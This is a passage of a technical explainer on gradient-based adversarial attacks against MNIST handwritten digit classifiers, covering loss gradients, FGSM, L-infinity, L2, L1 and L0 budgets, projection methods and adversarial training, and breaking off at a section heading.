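# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on handwritten digit classifiers: norm constraints and visible artefacts

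## Digit images, classifiers and input gradients

A gradient-based adversarial attack makes an image classifier err by changing an image's pixels in the direction that most raises the classifier's error. The attacker normally limits the size of the change to keep the image close to the original. Handwritten digits have been a test case for these attacks since 2013. A digit classifier takes a small grey image and returns one of the ten digits, and even a modest one gets about 99% of unaltered images right. Under attack, it can fail on nearly all of them. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small network to 98.63% accuracy, then reduced this to 0.41% by changing each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white.

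### The MNIST images

Most work on digits uses MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each labelled with the digit it shows. An image has 28 rows of 28 pixels, so a classifier receives it as 784 numbers. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) traces the images back to a large handwriting collection at the US standards agency NIST, to which Census Bureau employees and high-school students contributed. The makers of MNIST shrank each black-and-white scan to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, then centred it in the 28-by-28 frame by its centre of gravity. Shrinking produced the greys, because a coarse pixel on the edge of a stroke covers some ink and some paper and gets a value in between. The files store values from 0 to 255, which papers on attacks usually divide by 255.

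According to Yadav and Bottou, the first 5,001 test images come from students and the other 4,999 from 48 Census employees, whose neat digits cause few errors. A study that attacks only the first thousand test images therefore takes all of them from the harder half.

The strokes are white on a black background, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes, and most of every image is background. *Spatially-sparse convolutional neural networks* (2014) gives an average of 150 non-zero pixels per image, so on average 634 of the 784 pixels (81%) are exactly 0. Only 6% of the pixels in an average image are grey, with values between 0.2 and 0.8, according to the count in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) notes that 65 pixel positions are 0 in all 70,000 images.

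### From pixels to a loss

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, use a network small enough to describe completely. Its input $x$ is a list of 784 pixel values. Each of the 128 units in the first layer has a separate weight for each pixel. It multiplies the pixels by these weights, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This rule is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. A second layer of 64 units does the same with those 128 outputs. The last layer turns the 64 results into ten scores $z_0, \dots, z_9$, one for each digit, and the classifier's answer is the digit with the highest score. Training adjusts 109,386 weights and constants, written together as $\theta$. Convolutional networks apply the same small patch of weights at every position in the image, but they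 also start from pixels and end in ten scores.

Scores can be any size, so a function called softmax converts them into ten positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Researchers read $p_i$ as the probability that the network assigns to digit $i$. The cross-entropy loss then measures how badly the network did on an image whose true label is $y$:

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y$$

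The loss is 0.01 when the network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 when that probability is 0.01. In the experiment by Hummel and colleagues, the network correctly classified one test image as a 7 with probability 0.9986, so the loss was about 0.0014. After a one-step attack, the network classified the image as a 1 with probability 0.7069. The probability of a 7 was then at most 0.2931, so the loss was at least 1.2.

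These probabilities are a poor guide to whether an answer is right when someone has tampered with the image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) found that one of their MNIST networks misclassified 89.4% of attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### The gradient with respect to the pixels

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which requires the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Backpropagation computes these rates by applying the chain rule from the loss backwards through the layers. It first finds the rate at which the loss changes with each digit's score, which is $p_i$ for a wrong digit $i$ and $p_y - 1$ for the right digit $y$. To go back through a layer, it multiplies by that layer's weights and sets to 0 the entries for units that were switched off. For the network above, this gives a list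 $u$ of 128 numbers, the rates at which the loss changes with the sums in the first layer.

Training and attack part company only here. Write $W_1$ for the table of first-layer weights, with 128 rows and 784 columns. Then

$$\nabla_{W_1} L = u\,x^\top \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla_x L = W_1^\top u$$

The left-hand product gives the gradient for the weights, which training uses. The right-hand one is the input gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel while the weights stay fixed. So an attacker who can run ordinary training code needs one further multiplication. The input gradient has 784 entries and can itself be displayed as a 28-by-28 picture. Where an entry is positive, brightening the pixel raises the loss; where it is negative, darkening it does. For a small change $\delta$ to the image,

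$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \nabla_x L \cdot \delta$$

The approximation gets worse as $\delta$ grows, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

A classifier with no hidden layers has a single template of 784 weights for each digit. Its input gradient is the average of the ten templates, weighted by the classifier's current probabilities, minus the template of the correct digit. Moving an image along that gradient brightens the pixels that count towards the rival digits and darkens those that count towards the correct one.

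The two products also explain why an attack will change the 65 pixels near the border that are always black. Because $x$ is 0 at these pixels, the weight gradient is 0 there too, and in a fully connected network those weights keep their random starting values (unless the training method shrinks all weights as it goes). The input gradient at the same pixels is generally not 0, because it depends on these weights, even though they were not fitted to the data.

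### Adversarial examples and kinds of attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier err. In this report, it is a slightly changed digit image. The perturbation $\delta$ is the changed image minus the original, pixel by pixel.

An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true label and accepts any wrong digit as the result. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a wrong label chosen in advance, such as 3. A white-box attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute the input gradient exactly. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and must either learn from the classifier's outputs on chosen images or build adversarial examples on another network that may also fool the target, which is called transfer. All these attacks are made on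 a classifier that has already been trained, unlike attacks that corrupt the training data.

### From a slow search to a cheap one

Szegedy and colleagues posed the search as a problem of smallest change. Given an image $x$ and a wrong digit $t$, find the shortest $\delta$ for which the classifier answers $t$, with every pixel of $x+\delta$ staying between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this exactly for a neural network in reasonable time, so they solved a softened version, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates as

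$$\text{minimise } \; c\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + L(\theta, x+\delta, t) \quad\text{with } x+\delta \in [0,1]^{784}$$

Here $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the straight-line length of the perturbation, and $c$ sets how heavily a large change is penalised. A high $c$ keeps the image almost unchanged, so the classifier still labels it correctly, while a low $c$ lets the attack succeed but may change the image more than necessary. For each image, the method therefore runs a general-purpose optimiser (L-BFGS, in a form that respects the limits on pixel values), adjusts $c$, and runs the optimiser again.

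On a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, an adversarial change with a root mean square of 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to 0%. Random noise of 0.3 per pixel, about five times as large, caused an error rate of only 5% in the same network. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that random noise has no preferred direction, so its dot product with any fixed vector, including the gradient, averages out to zero.

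The 2013 paper also reported that a "relatively large fraction" of the examples transfer to other networks, though its MNIST results are more mixed. Images made for the 100-unit network caused 6.6% errors in a similar network with 200-unit layers, and images made for the 200-unit network caused 20.3% errors in the 100-unit one. Both rates are well above the 0% caused by noise of 0.1, but most of the images did not transfer. The perturbations were the smallest that worked on the original network, so they had little margin for fooling another.

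A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of a fixed size along the sign of the input gradient instead of searching for the smallest change. It needs only one backward pass per image. With changes of 0.25 per pixel, it gave a classifier without hidden layers an error rate of 99.9% on the MNIST test set. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into training as a defence, but their repeated optimisation made this impractical at scale. FGSM was fast enough to supply new examples throughout training.

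### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For an image $x$ with label $y$, the inner maximisation finds the perturbation in an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ that makes the loss largest. This worst loss is averaged over images from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the outer minimisation finds the weights $\theta$ that make the average as small as possible. The set $\mathcal{S}$ is normally a norm ball, which contains every perturbation up to a fixed size, called the budget $\varepsilon$.

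Adversarial training alternates between the attacker's problem, the inner maximum, and the defender's problem, the outer minimum. It attacks a batch of training images using the current weights, takes an ordinary training step on the attacked images, then attacks the next batch using the new weights. Danskin's theorem supports this procedure because it implies that the weight gradient at the worst perturbation can be used to lower the whole objective. Mądry and colleagues concede that the theorem's conditions do not quite hold, since ReLU networks are not differentiable everywhere and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. They rely instead on the observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. The network also had to be large enough, because the smallest ones ended up predicting the same digit for every image.

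The usual score for the result is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack, norm and budget. All three need stating. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues reached 99.2% on clean images after ordinary training and 6.4% under FGSM with a budget of 0.3. After adversarial training, the same design gave these figures at the same budget:

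| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM, white-box | 95.6% |
| Iterated attack (PGD), 40 steps, one start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 random starts | 89.3% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 random starts, on a separately trained copy (black-box) | 95.7% |

The network is the same in every row. When an attack fails, a better one might have succeeded, so every robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. A lower bound requires proof, as in certified accuracy, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines as the share of images for which a verification program proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer.

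### Why papers still use digits

Formal verification is also a large part of why researchers still use MNIST. According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), the difficulty of verifying a network depends mainly on how many of its units act non-linearly. Digits can be classified with small networks, which have fewer of these units. Even so, one verifier in *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) took an average of 318 minutes per MNIST image at a perturbation budget of 0.15, and the paper's fastest combination of verifiers took 170 minutes. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) used a four-layer network partly because it was small enough to verify easily. *FocusBranch* (2026), which verifies networks against changes to a few pixels, also used MNIST networks for most of its tests.

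Small networks also take little compute to train, so it is practical to train many of them. Ismalej and colleagues compared 48 across different kinds of adversarial training, and they list the restriction to small MNIST networks as one limitation of their study. Hummel and colleagues, who wrote for students, were drawn to digits because anyone can look at an attacked digit and see what happened.

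One standing objection to MNIST results is that researchers have overfitted to the test set through decades of reuse. Yadav and Bottou checked this by reconstructing 50,000 test digits that the makers of MNIST had never distributed. A classic convolutional network had an error rate of 0.82% on the official test set and 1.08% on the reconstructed digits, and the ranking of different classifiers stayed broadly the same. This is reassuring about clean accuracy, but they did not test robust accuracy.

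The other objection is more serious for adversarial work. When Mądry and colleagues applied their method to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, robust accuracy was only 45.8%, with a perturbation budget about a tenth of the one they used for digits. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* attributes the success on digits to their near-binary pixels. Rounding every pixel to black or white removes most perturbations of up to 0.3, and an ordinary network with this step added was about as robust as the adversarially trained one.

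## Choosing a norm and a budget, and projecting onto the ball

The budget of 0.3 in these MNIST results limits how much each pixel can change, but allows any number of pixels to change. A budget can instead limit the total change across the image, or the number of pixels that can change by any amount. A classifier can withstand one of these attacks and fail under another, so a robustness figure means little unless the norm is stated.

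### Four ways to measure a perturbation

Three of the four usual measures come from one formula, in which $n$ is the number of pixels:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$, the $L_p$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels, and with $p=2$ it is their straight-line length. As $p$ grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and in the limit, $L_\infty$, the norm equals the size of that change. $L_0$ is the number of pixels that change at all. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation does not double the count, but papers on attacks call it one. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white has size 1 under all four measures.

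An $L_\infty$ budget limits each pixel's change separately, so an attack can change every pixel by the full budget. With a budget of 0.3, it can turn the whole black background dark grey and the whole white stroke light grey at the same time.

An $L_2$ constraint limits the sum of the squared pixel changes, so a change of 0.3 uses nine times as much of that total as a change of 0.1. The attacker can make many faint changes or a few strong ones.

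$L_1$ limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes, so raising ten pixels by 0.1 counts the same as flipping one pixel completely. Gradient attacks with this budget tend to concentrate the change. If the loss were linear in the pixels, the attacker would do best to change the pixel with the largest gradient until it reached 0 or 1, then move to the next largest. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) calculates that for images with random pixel values, where a pixel has on average half the range left to move, the best step with a budget of 12 changes about 25 pixels. On a purely black-and-white digit, a pixel can move either the full range or not at all in the direction of the gradient, so the same budget would flip 12 pixels.

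$L_1$ attacks tend to make concentrated changes, but the $L_1$ budget does not require them to. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, capped the change to each colour value in three $L_1$ attacks on photographs. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained network, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success under caps of 32/255 (about 0.125) or tighter. For one of the attacks on CIFAR-10, the cap reduced the median largest change from 0.31 to 0.06, at about the same $L_1$ size. Results varied much more on adversarially trained networks, and the experiments did not include digits.

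An $L_0$ budget of 10 lets the attacker set any ten pixels to any value. The result could be ten white dots in the background or ten gaps in the stroke.

### Converting between them

If $k$ pixels each change by $\varepsilon$, the perturbation has an $L_\infty$ size of $\varepsilon$, an $L_2$ size of $\varepsilon\sqrt{k}$ and an $L_1$ size of $\varepsilon k$. The square root of 784 is 28, which makes the conversions for MNIST easy:

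| Perturbation of an MNIST image | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | $L_1$ | $L_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 235.2 | 784 |
| Half the pixels by 0.3 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 117.6 | 392 |
| Every pixel by 0.054 | 0.054 | 1.5 | 42 | 784 |
| Two pixels by 1 and a third by 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, derive 8.4 as the largest $L_2$ size that an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 permits. A gradient-based attack may well produce a perturbation nearer 5.9, because most pixels are already black and the attack cannot darken them further. If the gradient's signs divide evenly between positive and negative, roughly half of the image stays unchanged.

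An $L_2$ budget of 1.5 allows very different perturbations. The attacker can shift every pixel by 0.054, about 14 of the 255 steps between black and white, or flip two pixels completely and change a third pixel by half the range. The $L_1$ norm of the first perturbation is almost 17 times that of the second.

For the same reason, a robustness result in one norm carries over poorly to another. Every perturbation with an $L_2$ size of at most 0.3 also has an $L_\infty$ size of at most 0.3, so a classifier that is truly robust within the $L_\infty$ ball of radius 0.3 is also robust within the $L_2$ ball of the same radius. But an $L_2$ size of 0.3 is too small to move even one pixel a third of the way from black to white. An $L_2$ ball that contains the whole $L_\infty$ ball needs a radius of 8.4, and it then also contains images with 70 pixels flipped completely. For comparison, erasing a digit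 with 150 non-zero pixels takes an $L_2$ change of at most 12.2.

Any radius between these two needs a separate test. Mądry and colleagues attacked their $L_\infty$-trained MNIST network with $L_2$ budgets and reported quite good accuracy even at 4.5, which is enough to flip 20 pixels completely. They conceded that perturbations of that size could confuse a person. The measured accuracy is only an upper bound on the robust accuracy, so it does not establish that the network is robust at 4.5.

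### Where 0.1, 0.25 and 0.3 come from

The general argument for $L_\infty$ is based on measurement precision. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not change its answer when every pixel changes by less than that. Because this argument applies to each pixel separately, it makes sense to limit the largest change to any pixel. However, it justifies a budget of only about 0.004, and the usual budgets for MNIST are 25 to 75 times as large.

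For digits, they give a different reason in a footnote. Each MNIST pixel essentially encodes "ink" or "no ink", and its exact shade carries little information, so a classifier should cope with perturbations "within a range of width 0.5". They used this budget, which allows a change of 0.25 in either direction. They add that people can read such images without difficulty, but report no experiment testing this.

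The arithmetic behind the footnote is simple. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can raise a black pixel to at most $\varepsilon$ and lower a white one to at least $1-\varepsilon$, so the two stay apart by at least

$$(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon = 1 - 2\varepsilon$$

The remaining gap is 0.8 at a budget of 0.1, 0.5 at 0.25 and 0.4 at 0.3. As long as the gap is positive, a threshold at 0.5 recovers every pixel that was originally pure black or white.

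Any argument for a budget of 0.25 also justifies 0.1, which is common in teaching examples. A budget of 0.3 is harder to justify. It allows a range of width 0.6, slightly wider than the range justified in the footnote, and nothing special happens to black and white pixels between 0.25 and 0.3. Mądry and colleagues adopted 0.3 for their MNIST network and invited others to attack the network in a public challenge. The challenge's script checked that no pixel had changed by more than 0.3, and Galloway and colleagues had to disable this check to try larger changes. They describe the choice of what to defend against in such work as often arbitrary. That seems fair for 0.3, which is a convention useful mainly because results at the same budget can be compared.

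If a classifier first rounds every pixel to black or white, an $L_\infty$ attack can affect its output only by pushing pixels across the 0.5 threshold. A pixel can cross only if it starts within $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, so a larger budget lets the attacker flip more grey pixels. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the attacker can flip only pixels with values between 0.2 and 0.8, which number about 47 in an average image and lie at the edges of the strokes.

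The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues seems to have learned nearly the same trick. Galloway and colleagues found that all but three of the 32 small filters in its first layer were approximately zero. Each of those three had a single non-zero weight, so the layer only scaled the pixels and applied thresholds to them. Accuracy also fell sharply once the $L_\infty$ budget went a little beyond the 0.3 used in training, as one would expect if the network had fitted its thresholds to that number.

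At an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, the attacker can set every pixel to 0.5, turning every test image into the same uniform grey. A classifier must give that image a single label, which can be correct for only about one digit in ten. Mądry and colleagues pointed out this limit in response to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. That paper tested only with FGSM, the one-step attack, so the 70% must reflect the weakness of the attack. The grey image is at an $L_2$ distance of 14 and an $L_1$ distance of 392 from any purely black-and-white image.

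The $L_\infty$ ball also excludes changes that hardly matter to a reader. Galloway and colleagues added one constant to every pixel, increasing the constant past 0.3, and clipped the result to the valid range. This mostly changes the background's shade, and they argue that people easily read digits on a uniform background even at low contrast. Yet they report that the adversarially trained network handled such shifts worse than an undefended one. Both *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and Mądry and colleagues leave better measures of visual similarity to future research.

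### Projecting onto each ball

A gradient step often carries the perturbation out of the ball, and an iterated attack then projects it back to the nearest allowed point. "Nearest" refers to straight-line distance, whichever norm defines the ball. *Efficient Projection Algorithms onto the Weighted l1 Ball* (2020) defines the $L_1$ case in this way, and the same definition serves for any allowed set $\mathcal{S}$:

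$$P_{\mathcal{S}}(\delta) = \arg\min_{z\in\mathcal{S}} \lVert z-\delta\rVert_2$$

A four-pixel example shows how the results differ. Let $\delta = (0.4, -0.1, 0.2, 0)$ and the radius be 0.3, ignoring the pixel range for now.

**$L_\infty$.** The squared distance is a sum with one term per pixel, and the constraint $|z_i|\le\varepsilon$ also applies to each pixel separately. So each pixel has its own small problem, and the solution is to clip, as in the lecture notes of Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*:

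$$z_i = \max(-\varepsilon,\ \min(\varepsilon,\ \delta_i))$$

The example becomes $(0.3, -0.1, 0.2, 0)$. Only the change that was too large shrinks.

**$L_2$.** Here the pixels interact through their total. Adding a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives $z_i - \delta_i + \lambda z_i = 0$, or $z_i = \delta_i/(1+\lambda)$. Every entry shrinks by the same factor, so the nearest point lies on the line from $\delta$ to the origin:

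$$z = \delta\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}\Big)$$

The length of the example is $\sqrt{0.16+0.01+0.04} \approx 0.458$, so the factor is about 0.655 and the result about $(0.262, -0.065, 0.131, 0)$.

**$L_1$.** The same method now gives a subtraction in place of a division. For a positive entry that stays positive, the derivative condition is $z_i - \delta_i + \lambda = 0$, so the entry loses exactly $\lambda$. An entry smaller than $\lambda$ in absolute value goes to 0. This operation is called soft-thresholding:

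$$z_i = \operatorname{sign}(\delta_i)\,\max(|\delta_i| - \lambda,\ 0)$$

*Accelerated Projected Gradient Method for Linear Inverse Problems with Sparsity Constraints* (2007) proves that this is the projection when $\lambda$ makes the absolute values of $z$ add up to the radius. If $\delta$ is already inside the ball, $\lambda$ is 0 and the projection leaves $\delta$ unchanged.

Finding $\lambda$ takes a sort and an average. *Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2011) sets out the procedure for non-negative numbers, which also works here once the signs are removed. In the example, the absolute values in descending order are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. If only the largest stayed nonzero, $\lambda$ would be $0.4-0.3=0.1$, but then the 0.2 would stay nonzero as well. If the two largest stay nonzero, their sum must fall from 0.6 to 0.3, so $\lambda=(0.6-0.3)/2=0.15$.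 This is consistent because 0.2 is above 0.15 and 0.1 is below it. The projection is $(0.25, 0, 0.05, 0)$, with the small negative change set to zero. Sorting takes most of the computation, which grows as $n\log n$ and is trivial for 784 pixels.

Course slides from Tulane University recommend clipping for $L_\infty$ and normalisation for other balls. Normalisation gives the exact projection for $L_2$ but not for $L_1$. Rescaling the example to an $L_1$ size of 0.3 gives about $(0.171, -0.043, 0.086, 0)$, which is in the ball but 0.262 away from $\delta$, while the soft-thresholded point is 0.235 away. Rescaling also shrinks small changes without setting them to zero, so it does not make the perturbation sparser.

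For **$L_0$**, the budget is a number of pixels rather than 0.3. Resetting pixel $i$ to its original value adds $\delta_i^2$ to the squared distance, so the attacker should keep the largest changes at full size and reset the rest. With one pixel allowed, the example becomes $(0.4, 0, 0, 0)$. If two changes tie for the last place, two points are equally near and the attacker can take either.

### Keeping every pixel between 0 and 1

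The attacked image must also be a valid image, so $x_i+\delta_i$ has to stay between 0 and 1 for every pixel. This constraint affects most of a digit image, since black pixels can only get brighter and white ones can only get darker. It often matters little for colour photographs with small $L_\infty$ budgets.

For $L_\infty$ the extra condition causes no difficulty. The ball limits each pixel to an interval, the valid range does the same, and the overlap is again an interval. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) writes it as

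$$\max(-\varepsilon, -x_i)\ \le\ \delta_i\ \le\ \min(\varepsilon,\ 1-x_i)$$

With a budget of 0.3, a black pixel can change by anything from 0 to 0.3, a white pixel by −0.3 to 0, and a pixel at 0.9 by −0.3 to 0.1. Clipping once to these limits gives the exact projection. Most code clips to the budget first and then to the valid range, which gives the same result.

Saving the image can still break the limit slightly. A budget of 0.3 corresponds to 76.5 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. If a black pixel rises by the full 0.3 and the software rounds it up to 77, the change in the saved file is 0.302. Rounding towards the original value avoids this.

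For $L_2$ and $L_1$, the common method is to project onto the ball and then clip to the valid pixel range, which *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* calls a "lazy" projection. The original pixels are between 0 and 1, so clipping can only move a changed pixel back towards its original value and cannot increase any norm of the perturbation. The result therefore always satisfies both constraints, but it may not be the nearest point that does.

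To see this, suppose that the four pixels in the example had the original values $x = (0.9, 0, 0, 0)$. The first can rise by at most 0.1 and the second cannot go down. Clipping $\delta$ to the valid range alone gives $(0.1, 0, 0.2, 0)$. Its $L_1$ size is exactly 0.3 and its $L_2$ size is 0.224, so it already lies in both balls and is the exact answer for both. Projecting first gives something else:

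| Method, radius 0.3 | $L_2$ ball | $L_1$ ball |
|---|---|---|
| Project, then clip | (0.1, 0, 0.131, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0.05, 0) |
| Exact projection | (0.1, 0, 0.2, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0.2, 0) |
| Size after projecting and clipping | 0.165 | 0.15 |

In the $L_1$ case, half of the budget is unused. The projection reduced the change to the third pixel to allow a large change to the first, and the clip then removed most of that large change without restoring the change to the third.

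The exact $L_1$ projection applies the same soft threshold and the same clip, but chooses $\lambda$ with the clip taken into account:

$$z_i = \operatorname{clip}\big(\operatorname{sign}(\delta_i)\max(|\delta_i|-\lambda, 0),\ -x_i,\ 1-x_i\big), \qquad \sum_i |z_i| = \varepsilon$$

If clipping alone brings the total within the budget, $\lambda$ is 0, as in the example. With a radius of 0.2, $\lambda$ must be positive. Ordinary soft-thresholding would use $\lambda=0.2$ and, after clipping, leave $(0.1, 0, 0, 0)$. The exact method needs only $\lambda=0.1$ and returns $(0.1, 0, 0.1, 0)$, which uses the full 0.2. Clipping first and then soft-thresholding gives $(0.05, 0, 0.15, 0)$, which is 0.37 away from $\delta$, while the exact answer is 0.33 away.

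*Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) had already derived the form of this solution. Croce and Hein added an algorithm and showed that it takes essentially the same time as plain $L_1$ projection. They also proved that projecting and then clipping never gives a perturbation with a larger $L_1$ size than the exact method does, and that under fairly weak conditions the size is strictly smaller, so part of the allowed set is, in their words, "hidden" from the attack.

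The approximate projection weakens some attacks more than others. In a simulation with random images, Croce and Hein found that it had the worst effect on steps that change fewer than 50 values at a time. It moved those points deep inside the ball, while the exact projection kept them on the surface. They then ran several $L_1$ attacks on two CIFAR-10 networks with each projection, using 1,000 test images and a budget of 12. The exact projection raised the loss and lowered the robust accuracy in almost all cases. The improvement was large for their own attack and slight for the two older ones.

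The headline comparisons make the difference look bigger. On one of the networks, accuracy was 32.3% under SLIDE, an older attack, and 27.1% under the new attack, with 100 steps each. But the new attack also adapts its step size and the number of values it changes, so the gap of about five points can't be attributed to the projection alone.

There is reason to expect a larger effect on digits, though these experiments used only colour images. Suppose a step calls for a change of equal size in every pixel of a black-and-white digit, but half of the pixels are already at the limit of their range in the required direction. Projecting and then clipping leaves 71% of an $L_2$ budget in use and 50% of an $L_1$ budget. Later steps can recover some of the unused budget, but clipping limits them in the same way.

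For $L_0$, the solution is to clip before choosing the pixels. Croce and Hein's earlier *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) clips every pixel to the valid range, calculates how much nearer each clipped change brings the image to $\delta$, and keeps the $k$ pixels with the largest gains. If the first pixel in the example had been fully white, its proposed change of 0.4 would be impossible. Keeping the largest change and clipping afterwards would then leave no perturbation, whereas ranking by gain keeps the 0.2 on the third pixel. The same procedure can also limit how far each chosen pixel moves, by clipping to a narrower interval.

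All of these methods apply the limits while the attack is running. Clipping only the finished perturbation can make an attack succeed much less often. Shirian and colleagues tested $L_1$ attacks against a CIFAR-10 network with a cap of 16/255 per colour value. One attack succeeded on 92.2% of the images when they enforced the cap at every step, and on 46.7% when they clipped its final output. For another attack, the success rate fell from 91.9% to 3.8%. Clipping at the end removes part of the perturbation when the attack can no longer move that change elsewhere.

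## The one-step attack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the whole $L_\infty$ budget in a single step along the sign of the input gradient. This would be the most damaging perturbation within that budget if the loss were linear in the pixels. For real networks the loss is only approximately linear, and most arguments about FGSM concern how good that approximation is.

### Deriving the step

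Write $g$ for the input gradient $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$. In the linear approximation $L(\theta,x,y) + g\cdot\delta$, the attacker can change only the second term, which leaves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The budget limits each pixel separately, so the attacker can maximise each term of the sum on its own. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $\delta_i=\varepsilon$; if it is negative, the best choice is $-\varepsilon$. Either way the pixel adds $\varepsilon|g_i|$ to the loss, so

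$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g) \qquad\text{and}\qquad g\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1$$

A pixel with a tiny gradient therefore moves as far as the pixel with the steepest gradient. If a pixel's gradient is exactly 0, changing that pixel does not affect the linear approximation. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) defines sign(0) as 0, so the pixel stays unchanged.

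### The steepest step in other norms

The same argument works for any norm. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) defines the steepest direction as the perturbation of limited size that has the largest dot product with the gradient. FGSM uses this direction for the $L_\infty$ norm.

With an $L_2$ budget, the dot product is the length of $g$ times the length of $\delta$ times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when $\delta$ points along the gradient:

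$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}, \qquad g\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_2$$

Each pixel now moves in proportion to its gradient.

With an $L_1$ budget, each unit of change to pixel $i$ can raise the loss by $|g_i|$ to first order, so the attacker uses the whole budget on the pixel with the largest $|g_i|$. If this is pixel $k$, then $\delta_k=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_k)$ and all other entries are 0, according to *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022). If several pixels tie for the largest $|g_i|$, the attacker can divide the budget among them in any proportion, according to *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019).

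Lyu and colleagues obtain all three steps from one formula, in which $1/p+1/q=1$ and the operations apply pixel by pixel:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g)\left(\frac{|g|}{\lVert g\rVert_q}\right)^{1/(p-1)}$$

For $p=\infty$ the exponent is 0 and every pixel changes by the same amount. For $p=2$ the exponent is 1. As $p$ approaches 1 the exponent grows without limit, so the change shrinks to 0 at every pixel except the one with the steepest gradient.

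### A four-pixel example

Take a linear classifier with four pixels, weights $(2, -1, 1, -3)$ and a bias of 0.7. A positive score means "7" and a negative one means "3". The image $(0, 0, 1, 0.9)$ scores $0+0+1-2.7+0.7=-1.0$, so the classifier reads it as a 3. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.25 wants to raise the score:

| Pixel | Weight | Original value | After the step | After clipping | Gain in score after clipping |
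|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | −3 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Without clipping, the gain is $0.25\times(2+1+1+3)=1.75$ and the score rises to 0.75. With clipping, the attack still succeeds, but the score rises to only 0.25 because pixel 2 is already black and pixel 3 is already white.

The unclipped perturbation has an $L_2$ size of 0.5 and an $L_1$ size of 1. With those sizes as budgets, the $L_2$ step would gain 1.94 before clipping and the $L_1$ step would gain 3. The valid range also limits the $L_1$ step. Pixel 4 can fall by only 0.9, which gains 2.7, and the attacker can use the remaining 0.1 on pixel 1 to gain another 0.2.

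### Why small changes add up

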